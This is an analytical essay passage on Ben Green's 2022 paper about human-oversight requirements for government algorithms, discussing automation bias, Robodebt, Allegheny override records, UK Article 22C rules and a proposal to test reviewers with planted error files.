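Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks better drafting won't solve the problem. For the 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about two controversial risk-scoring tools. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human input be meaningful.

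Green explains their appeal through an old problem in public administration. Officials who deal with the public are supposed to treat everyone alike but also respond to each person's circumstances, and the more they do of one, the less they can do of the other. Requiring both software and a human reviewer looks like a sensible compromise, because the software is expected to provide consistency and the person flexibility.

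Human oversight works only if people can tell when the software is wrong, and Green concludes from the research that they can't do so reliably. Oversight rules then do harm as well as failing to help. An agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise face serious objections by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame a caseworker who had little chance of catching the mistake.

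Green proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution, without abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. Before adopting a tool for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. It would have to show that the tool suits the decision and improves on what officials already do, and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Human oversight could not justify a tool that violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy. The agency would publish its justification and could not start using the tool until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic body had approved it.

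Allegheny's override records are evidence against the strongest version of the first half of this argument, but Green is right that a legislature should not assume reviewers catch errors without evidence. None of the binding rules in the table requires an agency to provide that evidence, although a legislature might require similar proof that a smoke alarm works.

The claim that oversight legitimises bad tools is harder to prove, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have dropped without oversight. Robodebt is a poor example because it kept staff out of the process. The British rules are a better example, because under them adding an official removes legal duties as well as making a tool look respectable.

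### What can be said for imperfect review

One reply to Green is that review has a purpose besides accuracy. On this view, a person who loses a benefit is owed an answer from someone who can hear an objection and give reasons, even if the decision seldom changes. A hearing treats the claimant as someone with a say in the matter, which a more accurate program would not do.

This seems right as a defence of appeals, but not of every kind of human involvement. The claimant never meets the official who signs off a screen of recommendations and usually can't say anything to them, so the signature does little for anyone's dignity. Green's argument hardly applies to appeals, because Green defines oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, and a tribunal member hears from the claimant later. One can therefore accept Green's argument about signatures and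 still want a stronger right to contest decisions.

The other reply is that legislators could meet Green's objection and still keep the human by requiring agencies to test oversight. A test need not be large. If an agency slipped 50 files with known errors and 50 correct ones into its officials' ordinary work, and they changed 15 of the wrong results and five of the right ones, that gap of 20 percentage points would rarely arise by chance. With only 20 files of each kind, the same rates would leave real doubt. One hundred files is a tiny share of a big agency's work, although someone has to make them convincing and ensure that no planted result reaches a real person.

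Britain could adopt such a requirement without a new Act. Ministers could use their existing power to specify what counts as "meaningful" human involvement, and exclude an official's review unless the agency has tested that kind of review within, say, the past year and found that it catches errors. An agency that chose not to run the test could still use its software, but it would have to give people the Article 22C safeguards.

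Testing after launch is weaker than Green's proposal in one respect, because a bad tool may harm people before the results arrive. A published justification for Robodebt would have had to address the results of its pilots. But advance approval depends on the agency telling the truth, and Robodebt's history gives little reason to assume that it will. A good result before launch would also reveal little about officials who have used the system for two years, so the approval would need to expire, with new tests before renewal.
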